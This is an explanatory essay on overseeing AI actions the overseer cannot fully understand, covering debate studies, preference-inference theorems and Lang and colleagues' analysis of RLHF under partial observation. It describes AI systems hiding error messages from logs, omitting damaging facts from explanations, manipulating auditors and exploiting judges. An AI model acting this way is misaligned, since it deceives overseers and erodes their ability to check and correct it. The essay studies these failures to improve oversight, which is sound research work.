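Christiano describes a similar problem, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that the overseer cannot understand. The overseer can judge the design by how it looks to him, rely on the AI's explanation, or build the accelerator and see what happens.

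An overseer who judges actions by appearance and rejects whatever he doesn't understand will lose actions that are good but unfamiliar. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature its factory tempers steel. This might be an excellent question, but the overseer would need to know a lot about the design and about metallurgy to recognise that.

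The auditor must be able to pick the useful email out of perhaps a million similar ones, not just confirm that it is reasonable, because an AI trained this way chooses the step that will look best in an audit, whether or not it helps the project. Byrnes compares the AI to an employee who believes, each time he is about to press Send, that the world will then end and his boss will send him to heaven or hell based on the email. He cares how the email looks to her, not what the supplier will answer. This training also rules out good actions that have no explanation a person could follow, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

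Caution of this kind doesn't even keep out all the bad actions. X would still get through, because Hugh thinks he understands it. Christiano also doubted that anyone could sort actions into those they understand and those they don't, because any action has many consequences they understand and many they don't.

If the overseer relies on explanations, he has to make sure the AI gives honest ones. Christiano considered rewarding the AI with the overseer's rating plus a bonus for how informative its explanation was. But Saunders pointed out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. In the database example, suppose a fully informative explanation earns a bonus of 5. An honest account of X reduces its rating to −2, for a total of 3. Y with an honest account earns 13, and X with no explanation earns 10, so the AI chooses Y. But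 Hugh can't see what an explanation leaves out. A fluent account of X that never mentions the records might earn nearly the full bonus, for a total of almost 15, and then the AI chooses X.

Byrnes expects explanations to change during training from making clear why a step is worthwhile, to gradually more elaborate arguments, to subtle manipulation, or outright disinformation where auditors can't check. He regards this as much less serious than an AI manipulating its auditors into helping it escape. He may be right, but disinformation about a dangerous step could do a lot of harm even if the AI never escapes.

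Waiting for results gives the overseer information that neither appearance nor explanation can, but he may have to wait a long time. There is about an 11% chance that X will go well ten times in a row, and Hugh will feel more confident after each success. If the chance of deletion were one in a thousand, he would have to run X a thousand times on average to see a deletion, and by then the records would already be gone.

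Waiting also brings back the incentive to scheme, because the AI now benefits from any sequence of actions that leaves Hugh impressed at the end. Shah suggested letting a whole sequence play out and then approving or disapproving of each action in it. Ngo found this interesting but pointed out that if the early actions mislead the supervisor about how well things have gone, he will approve of them all and training will reinforce them. Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation over some number of actions, the supervisor should judge before that many have passed. Even without waiting, overseers use some hindsight, since people often approve of an action because similar ones worked out before. Christiano thought an overseer couldn't give up this kind of reasoning without making the AI much less useful.

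### The overseer inside the AI

Byrnes raises two objections to approval-directed agents, both taken from Demski. One is that people can't inspect so many plans, which leaves most of the judging to a learned imitation of the overseer. The other is that people may not be able to inspect even a single plan, because it consists of concepts they can't read. An imitation that learned from Hugh's ratings would also inherit his ignorance and give X a 10 every time.

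Byrnes also objects that the AI can be only about as competent as its overseer, because the imitation of Hugh screens the AI's ideas while it is still thinking. In his essay on process-based supervision, he considers this limitation so serious that he doubts whether such an AI could get anything significant done. He grants that the method solves a narrower problem. If training never rewards an AI for the real-world results of its actions, training can't reinforce a habit of acquiring money or influence through those results. But he expects an AI trained this way to develop some long-term aims anyway, because thinking about the future helps it predict what auditors will approve of.

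### Whether assistants can close the gap

The main reply to these objections is that Hugh doesn't have to judge alone. In iterated amplification, several copies of the current AI help him. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The AI that proposes X still gains by leaving out the records, as Saunders worried, but its opponent gains by mentioning them. Task decomposition divides a question into parts that people or AI systems can answer separately.

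All of this assumes that some assistant knows about the records and has a reason to mention them. Hugh must also judge correctly whether the warning is true. If he relies on decomposition, one of the parts has to be a question about the records.

The results for debate are encouraging but modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Before reading a debate, 41.3% of the judges picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Groups of judges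 casting weighted votes did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

After a debate, more than four judges in ten still chose the wrong statement, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing. These debaters had not been trained to win debates. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debaters trained with a weaker AI as judge learned to exploit the judge's flaws, although another research group found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback.

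People can't make billions of judgements, so it also matters how well debate works with AI judges. Carro and colleagues found mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When panels of similar AI judges deliberated together, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

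*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the position of a judge with a single adviser. It reports that in earlier experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The experimenters had told those advisers to defend the wrong answer half the time, so we can't assume the same error rate in ordinary use. But the experiments show that people often miss what an adviser has left out, and Hugh would have to notice such an omission to catch the bad account of X.

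People can also trust an assistant too much or too little. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people rating whether statements were factually correct. Showing them the AI's full output led them to rely on it too much. A debate contrasting two outputs seemed to prevent this, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right, and they may have ignored the debate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, from factual questions to detecting deception. It compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small model by 2026 standards. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, while majority votes of the human participants were right 49.9% of the time. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so human judgement could add little.

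They then tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's two likeliest answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions where the AI's suggestions were correct. Accuracy did not improve significantly on questions where the suggestions were wrong, which are where an overseer is most needed.

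Their other method bears directly on small actions. The AI split each question into parts, answered them, and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but it did not raise accuracy on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive. If so, people could answer each part correctly without ever judging whether the AI was deceptive.

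*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a more favourable result among people checking default judgments, which are rulings against someone who failed to respond to a lawsuit. Without help, the reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. With its help, they did better than the AI on most of them. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most. However, a default judgment has to meet a known list of requirements, so these reviewers at least knew which questions to ask, whereas Hugh doesn't know that he should ask about the records.

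Any such help also has to keep working as the AI being checked grows stronger. Engels and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), measured how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system in four games, including a debate and a hunt for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate of the methods tested. But with every method, the overseer succeeded less often as the other system grew stronger.

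## Proofs and simulations on telling mistakes from preferences

Even if assistants closed the knowledge gap, so that Hugh, the overseer, knew everything the AI knows about each action, he could still reason badly. An AI that learned from his choices or ratings would still have to work out which of them were mistakes, and it can't do that from his behaviour alone.

### One behaviour, many explanations

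Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills and biases. Applying it to R gives the person's policy π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R.

Suppose Hugh always takes the stairs instead of the lift. He may like stairs and choose what he likes, hate stairs and reliably choose what he hates, or have no preference and a decision process that picks the stairs whatever he wants. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching him for longer won't show which is right.

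The general proof is just as short. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every behaviour. More data wouldn't solve the problem, because Mindermann and Armstrong already let the observer know exactly what the person would do in every state.

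If someone seems to pursue a reward function R sensibly, one especially awkward alternative explanation is that they want the opposite and get everything backwards. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If p and R fit someone's behaviour, then −p and −R fit it equally well, because the two minus signs cancel.

This ambiguity can lead to large losses. Suppose an AI has to choose tea or coffee for Hugh, who could value each at anything from −1 to 1. If it always serves tea, it can lose up to 2, because he may value tea at −1 and coffee at 1. If it tosses a coin, it loses at most 1 on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to extend this to any task. Whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that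 fits the person's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. One might hope that the correct pair has the shortest program.

But a program for any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour becomes a program for the behaviour itself if you add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. And some silly pairs are hardly more complicated than it. One combines a planner that always produces this behaviour with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a perfectly greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever Hugh does and 0 for anything else, which implies that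 he has never made a mistake. The opposite of the right explanation differs from it by two minus signs, so it is about equally simple.

The right explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, though Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this without proving it. It would have to account for oddities such as the anchoring effect, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influence how much they will pay for goods, and for why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

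These results depend somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest string. But the proofs require only a language that can express simple operations briefly, such as adding a minus sign, and most languages can.

Nobody would seriously believe that Hugh does the opposite of what he wants, but we reject the idea because of a prior belief about what people are like, not because of his behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call such a belief a *normative assumption*. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must share assumptions of this kind. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an AI learning what people want, but it does show that somebody has to tell the AI something about how people err, and that the AI's conclusions depend on whether what it was told is true.

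### Ratings are behaviour too

Asking Hugh to rate atomic actions doesn't avoid the theorem, because his ratings are behavior too. The planner is now whatever turns his preferences about the AI's actions into ratings. One possible planner produces the ratings he gave regardless of his preferences, so those ratings are compatible with any preferences.

Suppose a rater gives a polite email 9 and a blunt one 4. He may value politeness, he may want the AI to be blunt but find himself charmed by flattery, or he may have misread the instructions and be using the scale upside down. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the action, so it applies to ratings of single keystrokes as much as to ratings of whole projects. Asking him whether he meant his ratings only produces more behaviour to interpret, and Mindermann and Armstrong note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the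 order of the questions.

So "people are nearly rational when consequences are obvious" is a normative assumption. It may well be true, but no set of ratings can establish it without another assumption. Researchers can test it where they already know the right answer, such as by asking people to check a line of arithmetic. They can't do the same for preferences, because they have no independent record of what a person wants. *Human irrationality* gives this as a reason for studying simulated people. If experimenters asked volunteers to write down their reward functions, they would have to guess which biases had affected the answers.

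The theorem is less of a problem for Christiano's approval-directed agent, which only has to predict Hugh's ratings and can do so from his behaviour alone. Problems arise when designers treat the predicted ratings as what Hugh wants, or ask the AI to correct his mistakes.

### Goal inference with unlimited data

Christiano reached a similar conclusion by considering an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it leaves out most of the practical difficulties, and he considered it wide open. Even a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world would be hard to interpret.

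Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, can't separate a person's mistakes from their preferences. Christiano called the error model, which describes those mistakes, "the main affair." A perfect model of a driver drives exactly like the driver, mistakes included. To drive better, the AI has to know which parts of the driver's behaviour to discard.

He doubted that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Evolution produced a mess of interacting processes in the brain, not a rational planner with some noise added. If a scientist did find a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it might well be reproductive success, which most people don't want an AI to pursue for them.

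Christiano made an exception for narrow domains where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. He thought the approach could work for driving from A to B, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

Judging atomic actions does not make every decision narrow. Driving is narrow because the effects of turning the wheel mostly stay on the road, where the driver soon sees them. Writing one line of a city's building rules is just as small an action, but its effects can last for decades.

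### How wrong the assumption can be

Any assumption about human error will be at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much error a slightly wrong assumption causes in the inferred reward. In their setting, one or more numbers, θ, describe the reward function. The learning system assumes some model of human choice, such as Boltzmann rationality, and picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely under that model. They compare the error in θ with how far the assumed model's choice probabilities are from the real person's, using a standard measure called divergence.

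Hong and colleagues first prove that a tiny divergence from the assumed model of behavior can cause an enormous error. Suppose people choose a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end they prefer. Pat has a θ near 0 and so prefers low numbers, but also especially likes a tiny sliver of numbers next to 1. Pat seldom chooses from that sliver because it is so narrow, so the Boltzmann model describes Pat almost perfectly. But Pat chooses from it more often than from any other sliver of the same width. If the system sees Pat choose 1, it infers that θ is near 1, which is almost as wrong as possible. They prove that someone like Pat exists for any set of observations, as long as the possible actions form a continuous range.

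They think such people are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the observed actions and not similar ones. That is a fair point about people demonstrating a task, but it is less reassuring about ratings of an AI's actions, because an AI that searches for high ratings will tend to find the small sets of actions that the overseer rates too highly.

The encouraging half of their work is a guarantee that holds under two conditions:

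average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. One condition is that a single θ fits the person's behaviour best. The other is *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that the fit gets worse at an increasing rate as θ moves away from its best value. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens. Hong and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never lead that person to prefer vanilla.

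With plenty of data, the guarantee follows from comparing how well the true θ and the best-fitting θ fit. Because the assumed model is wrong by a divergence of D, the true θ falls short of a perfect fit by D. The best-fitting θ can't do better than a perfect fit, so it beats the true one by at most D. If the two are a distance d apart, strong log-concavity means that the true θ fits worse by at least c·d²/2. So c·d²/2 is at most D, and d² is at most 2D/c. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits the typical error to 0.2, and one of 0.005 limits it to 0.1.

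Both conditions can fail. Hong and colleagues construct a small grid in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who moves up might therefore have either of two quite different preferences.

The guarantee can also be weak when the conditions hold. If the person misjudges what actions lead to, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most the size of the misjudgement times

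2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

With two actions and a largest reward of 1, this multiplier is 400 at γ = 0.9 and 40,000 at γ = 0.99. The error may therefore grow very fast even if it grows only in proportion to the bias.

Their simulations turned out much better than these worst cases. In one set, simulated people crossed a grid containing lava, a modest reward nearby and a larger one further away, with a 30% chance of slipping on each move. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In another set, simulated pilots played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some misjudged the thrust, and others hadn't finished learning to fly. In both sets, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward.

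Ten real people then played Lunar Lander with simplified controls. They tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate their combined play, then had the learning system assume that the players flew like various mixtures of this imitation and a near-perfect pilot. The closer the mixture came to the imitation, the more accurately the system inferred where the players had been trying to land, and no small error in the model of the players led to a terrible inference.

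This is good evidence that better models of people can lead to better inferences. But the system had to learn only one number, the position of the pad, and the experimenters knew the right answer because they had set it.

### Which mistakes do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) looks for wrong assumptions that do no harm when data is unlimited. A system that wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality can still find the best policy, as long as the person takes every action occasionally and takes the best one most often in every situation. For example, if tea is better than coffee, the system can learn from someone who picks tea 55% of the time, whatever their reasons, but it will go wrong with someone whose bias leads them to pick coffee 90% of the time.

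This is one of the most precise statements of what the proposal needs from Hugh. It also looks quite achievable, since he only has to favour the best action more often than any other, which doesn't require him to be nearly rational. But he has to do this in every situation, and "best" takes into account everything that follows from the action. The condition fails if he consistently prefers even one dangerous command to a safe one.

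When an AI can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones, it needs a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. In that case, the Boltzmann model can tolerate errors only in β, and a system that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any error in that assumption. Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly all plausible models of human choice can fail if they include the wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to.

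At that point they expected small errors of this sort to do only a little harm. Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that nobody can guarantee this. Suppose the system assumes that people discount the future at γ = 0.99. It might infer a reward function that gives a reward of 9,900 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.99 the later penalty counts as 9,900, so the two cancel and the person's behaviour gives no sign of them. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.98, the penalty counts as only 9,800. An AI that later plans with the correct factor will get a net reward of 100 for entering the room, perhaps enough to outweigh everything the person cares about.

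They also prove that a tiny change in observed behaviour can completely change the inferred preferences. At β = 1, someone who values tea 0.001 more than coffee picks tea 50.025% of the time. If the system observes 49.975% instead, it infers the opposite preference. The error hardly matters if the person is almost indifferent, but it matters a great deal if they have strong preferences and choose almost at random because they can't tell which drink is which.

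Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues about how to measure the error. Hong and colleagues' measure treats doubling every reward in a reward function as a large change, although the ranking of policies stays the same. Two reward functions with tiny values can be very close by that measure and yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They also object that in most real cases more than one reward function ties for the best fit to the data.

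These are good objections, but the Lunar Lander results are still relevant. A system that learns only the position of a landing pad can't learn hidden rewards and penalties. A large neural network can represent far more reward functions, so Skalse and Abate's results apply more closely to it. Still, they show only that bad reward functions can fit the data, not how often a learning algorithm will choose one. They suggest that restricting the permitted reward functions might exclude the bad ones, provided it doesn't also exclude the true one.

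The proposal has an advantage here if Hugh rates each action only as good or bad in itself. Such a rating involves no discounting or forecast, so the system can't misinterpret it by making wrong assumptions about either. If he rates an action by what it will lead to, the system can again get both wrong.

### Learning the biases instead

An AI could try to learn how people err instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people walking around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others procrastinated, were short-sighted, or overestimated or underestimated how often their moves would succeed. Each of the six types also had a noisy version. A neural network designed to imitate planning had to learn how each of the twelve turned rewards into behaviour.

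Shah and colleagues tried two methods, both of which assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. In the first, the system learned a model of how the person plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. It then kept that model fixed and inferred the person's rewards in 1,000 other tasks. The second method used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to copy a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together until they fitted the person's behaviour. Starting from a perfect planner amounts to assuming that people are close to rational.

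Shah and colleagues scored each inference by the share of the available reward an AI would collect if it planned perfectly using the inferred rewards.

| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume Boltzmann | Learn biases, some rewards known | Learn biases, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Noisy, otherwise rational | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
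| Noisy procrastinator | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Noisy and short-sighted | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed model. It helped most with the noisy procrastinator when the system was given some of the rewards. Without them, learning did no better for the procrastinator than the Boltzmann assumption.

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem predicts that the system should do poorly if it has neither known rewards nor a near-rational starting point. Shah and colleagues also tested this case by having the network learn the planner and the rewards together from scratch, and the average score fell to 2.6%.

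Learning also lowered scores, because the neural network planned only approximately. An exact planner that assumed rationality scored 98.1% when the person planned perfectly, while both learning methods scored less than 90%. The exact planner also did better for every biased person whose choices contained no noise, but it scored only 8.7% for the noisy person with no other bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefits of learning biases were smaller than the losses from approximate planning, and that AI would need some middle ground between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. Given the results for noisy people, that seems to undervalue learning a little, though better planning networks would clearly help.

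Designers could apply the method with known rewards by asking Hugh to rate small actions whose value they already know, learning how he errs, and correcting his other ratings accordingly. But this works only if he errs in the same way on both sets of actions, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Hugh's mistakes on familiar code may be a poor guide to his mistakes on a design he has never seen.

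### When irrational people are easier to read

In simulations for *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that seven of eight kinds of irrationality could reveal more about what a simulated person wanted than perfect rationality did, when the observer knew the kind of irrationality and its strength. The eight kinds included random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The researchers used small random decision problems with 64 possible reward functions and calculated exactly what an ideal observer would conclude.

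This happens because rational people often act the same way even when their preferences differ. In one grid, a rational person always took a detour around a hole to reach a reward worth 4, whether a smaller reward nearby was worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person went for the smaller reward when it was worth 1, which revealed that they valued it. Noise can also help, because how often someone picks the worse option roughly indicates how much worse they consider it.

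The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. An observer who identified the reward function with certainty would have gained 1.39 units of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged neatly into traffic under all four reward functions, so the observer gained only 0.004 units. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the observer gained 0.70 units.

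The benefit disappears when the observer models a person wrongly, for instance by assuming that a short-sighted person is Boltzmann-rational. Across the simulations, treating systematically biased people as merely noisy could leave the observer worse off than making no inference.

An imperfect model still helped, though. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even an observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another did better than one who ignored short-sightedness.

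These results suggest that near-rationality matters less than the proposal assumes. An AI may learn more from a biased person whose biases it understands than from a nearly rational one. Numerical ratings narrow the difference, since a person can state how much better one action is without revealing it through occasional mistakes. But Chan and colleagues simulated each bias by altering one part of a formula for rational planning, while real people have many biases at once, and someone still has to identify them.

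### How rating errors add up

An AI that acts on ratings may use thousands of them in a row, so small errors could add up. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) derives a limit on how much an agent can lose this way.

Suppose Hugh rates each action by its value Q, which includes everything that would follow if the AI then acted as well as possible. Suppose also that his ratings are never off by more than e, and that the AI always takes the top-rated action. If the best action is worth 8 and e is 0.1, Hugh rates it at 7.9 or higher. Another action can match that rating only if it is actually worth at least 7.8, so the AI loses at most 0.2, or 2e, by choosing it.

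The AI then faces another choice and may lose something again. Let L be the most it can lose in total from any starting point. It loses up to 2e now and up to L from the next step onwards, which counts as γL today. *Upper bounds on policy loss* sets out the same reasoning for costs instead of rewards:

L ≤ 2e + γL

L ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the AI can earn a total discounted reward of at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the ratings are never off by more than e = 0.1, it can still lose up to 0.2/0.01 = 20, a fifth of that maximum.

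Singh and Yee presented their result as reassuring, because it means small errors can't lead to arbitrarily bad performance. The bound holds for systematic errors as well as random ones, so raters could share a bias as long as its effects were small everywhere. It also describes the worst case. For instance, if Hugh overrates every action in a situation by the same amount, the AI's choice doesn't change.

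But e is the largest error on any action in any situation, not the average. Values here run from 0 to 100, and at e = 0.5 the possible loss reaches 100, so the guarantee no longer rules out any loss once Hugh misjudges a single action by half a percent of the range. If a learned imitation of Hugh supplies the ratings, its errors count towards e too. Being right about most actions doesn't protect Hugh if the AI searches out the few he overrates.

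If Hugh doesn't understand an action, his error in rating it can be large. He might rate a disaster as the best possible outcome, an error of 100. The formula then gives an upper limit of 20,000 on the AI's loss, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100 anyway.

Smaller steps can weaken the guarantee further. Suppose the designers divide each step into ten, so that each new step earns up to 0.1 and the discount factor rises to about 0.999. The AI can still earn about 100 in total. But if Hugh's ratings are still off by up to 0.1, the possible loss rises from 20 to about 199, which is more than the AI can earn, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. To restore it, Hugh would have to judge each step ten times as accurately, which is hard if he still has to forecast how the whole project will turn out.

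## Proofs about overseers who see or understand less than the AI

Singh and Yee's limit on the AI's losses holds whatever causes the errors in the ratings. But if Hugh, the overseer, makes errors because he can't see part of what the AI does, the AI's actions affect which errors he makes, and training favours the actions he overrates. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assuming Hugh is otherwise rational.

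### Rating what one can see

In the standard model of RLHF, Hugh compares two sequences of events, s and s′, and knows exactly what happened in each. He prefers s with probability

P(s over s′) = σ(β · [G(s) − G(s′)])

G is the return of a sequence, the sum of its rewards. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a difference in return into a probability. With β = 1, a difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options.

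In Lang and colleagues' model, Hugh sees only observations, such as the lines of a log file. He forms a belief about what happened and chooses on that basis:

P(o over o′) = σ(β · [E(G | o) − E(G | o′)])

Here o is what Hugh observes. E(G | o) is the average return of the sequences he thinks could have produced it, weighted by how likely he considers each one. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic, since real people don't calculate expected returns, and they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

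If Hugh chooses based on his beliefs but the learning system uses the standard formula, then with enough comparisons the system learns how good each sequence looks to Hugh and wrongly treats that as how good the sequence is. Training then produces the policy that looks best to him.

### The hidden error message

In their main example, an AI installs graphics-card drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5.

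Hugh, the overseer, reads only the log. The AI can suppress error messages by adding a few characters to its command. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the AI had stopped after installing the drivers. Hugh dislikes hidden failures slightly more than open ones, so a hidden failure carries a penalty of 6.

Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, Hugh thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped and that it hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so he values a silent log at −2. An open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and he sees it for what it is. A failure therefore looks better to him when the AI hides it. Averaging over successes and failures gives:

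| After installing the drivers, the AI... | True value | Value as it looks to Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hugh reasons correctly and knows what he wants, but RLHF still teaches this AI to hide its errors, which leaves him worse off.

A more suspicious overseer would do better in this case. The AI no longer benefits from hiding failures once Hugh is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals one. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated systems with different levels of overseer suspicion, the AI switched to open logging at exactly the predicted level.

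But suspicion can also lead the AI to the wrong policy. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, so the AI should stop after installing the drivers. If Hugh is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, he values stopping at −4.4. He correctly values an open attempt at CUDA at −2.5, so the AI makes an attempt that will probably fail, just to avoid seeming to hide one. No level of suspicion leads to the right policy here, because a hidden attempt ends either in a visible success or in the same log as stopping, and therefore always looks better than stopping.

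The problem would disappear if Hugh knew the AI's policy and reasoned perfectly about it. For example, if he knew that the AI always tries CUDA and hides its errors, he would know that every silent log means a failure. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separately measure how much Hugh overrates and underrates the AI's behaviour on average. They use these averages to define two failures, each by comparison with another policy.

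*Deceptive inflation* means that the AI looks better to Hugh and he overrates it more. Hiding errors is an example, because it raises his average overrating from 0 to 1.5. The definition depends only on these effects, so the AI doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

*Overjustification* means that Hugh underrates the AI less but the true result is worse. For example, the nearly hopeless installation reduces his underrating from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true value by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

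Both failures can arise in the same job. In another of their examples, the AI can install NumPy, a Python software library, and the normal log records failures but not successes. A success is worth 5 to Hugh and a failure is worth -1. The AI can make the log record successes too, but the added clutter reduces the value of a success to 4. If installation works half the time, attempting it is worth 2 on average with the normal log and 1.5 with the fuller one.

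Suppose Hugh thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success. A quiet installation then looks worse to him than doing nothing, so the AI chooses the one that clutters the log. If he thinks the chance is 90%, he values a silent log at 4.5, and the AI does best by installing nothing. Hugh wants the AI to install NumPy quietly, but it never learns to do so, whatever probability he assigns.

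Lang and colleagues' theorem covers any case where the policy that looks best to Hugh isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to him. Compared with the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that a given state of the world always produces the same observation, that the AI sees the whole state, that the learning system has unlimited comparisons, and that Hugh chooses according to the belief-based formula.

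The result follows because the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals Hugh's average overrating minus his average underrating. The best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its gap is larger. Hugh must therefore either overrate it more than the truly best one, which is deceptive inflation because it also looks better, or underrate it less, which is overjustification because it is also worse.

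The theorem doesn't show how often the two policies differ or how much damage this does. There is no damage if the best policy also looks best, as it does in the first CUDA example once Hugh is suspicious enough.

Lang and colleagues discuss whole sequences of events, so applying their theorem to atomic actions is an inference, though a small one, because the theorem holds for tasks of any finite length, including a single action. In the CUDA example, the AI already makes its decisive choice with a single command. If Hugh rates only that command, based on the log it leaves, a log that shows no errors is as ambiguous as before, and hiding errors still looks better.

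Showing Hugh the command itself would help. If he reads it before it runs and knows what the extra characters do, he can give it a low rating. Step-by-step oversight often gives people this kind of access, which is an advantage. But the benefit comes from what Hugh sees, and he would notice the same characters when reviewing the whole script. Lang and colleagues expect people to see less of what AI systems do as tasks become more complex, because checking everything takes too long. Dividing the work into more steps doesn't reduce the amount to read.

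### Correcting for what the overseer believed

If the learning system knows what Hugh believes when he sees a given log, it can use the belief-based formula to look for returns that would explain his choices. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes identifies the true return of every sequence, up to a constant that doesn't affect the AI's decisions. It fails when some change to the rewards would alter the returns but leave Hugh's expected return the same for every observation. They call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*, and no amount of feedback can reduce it.

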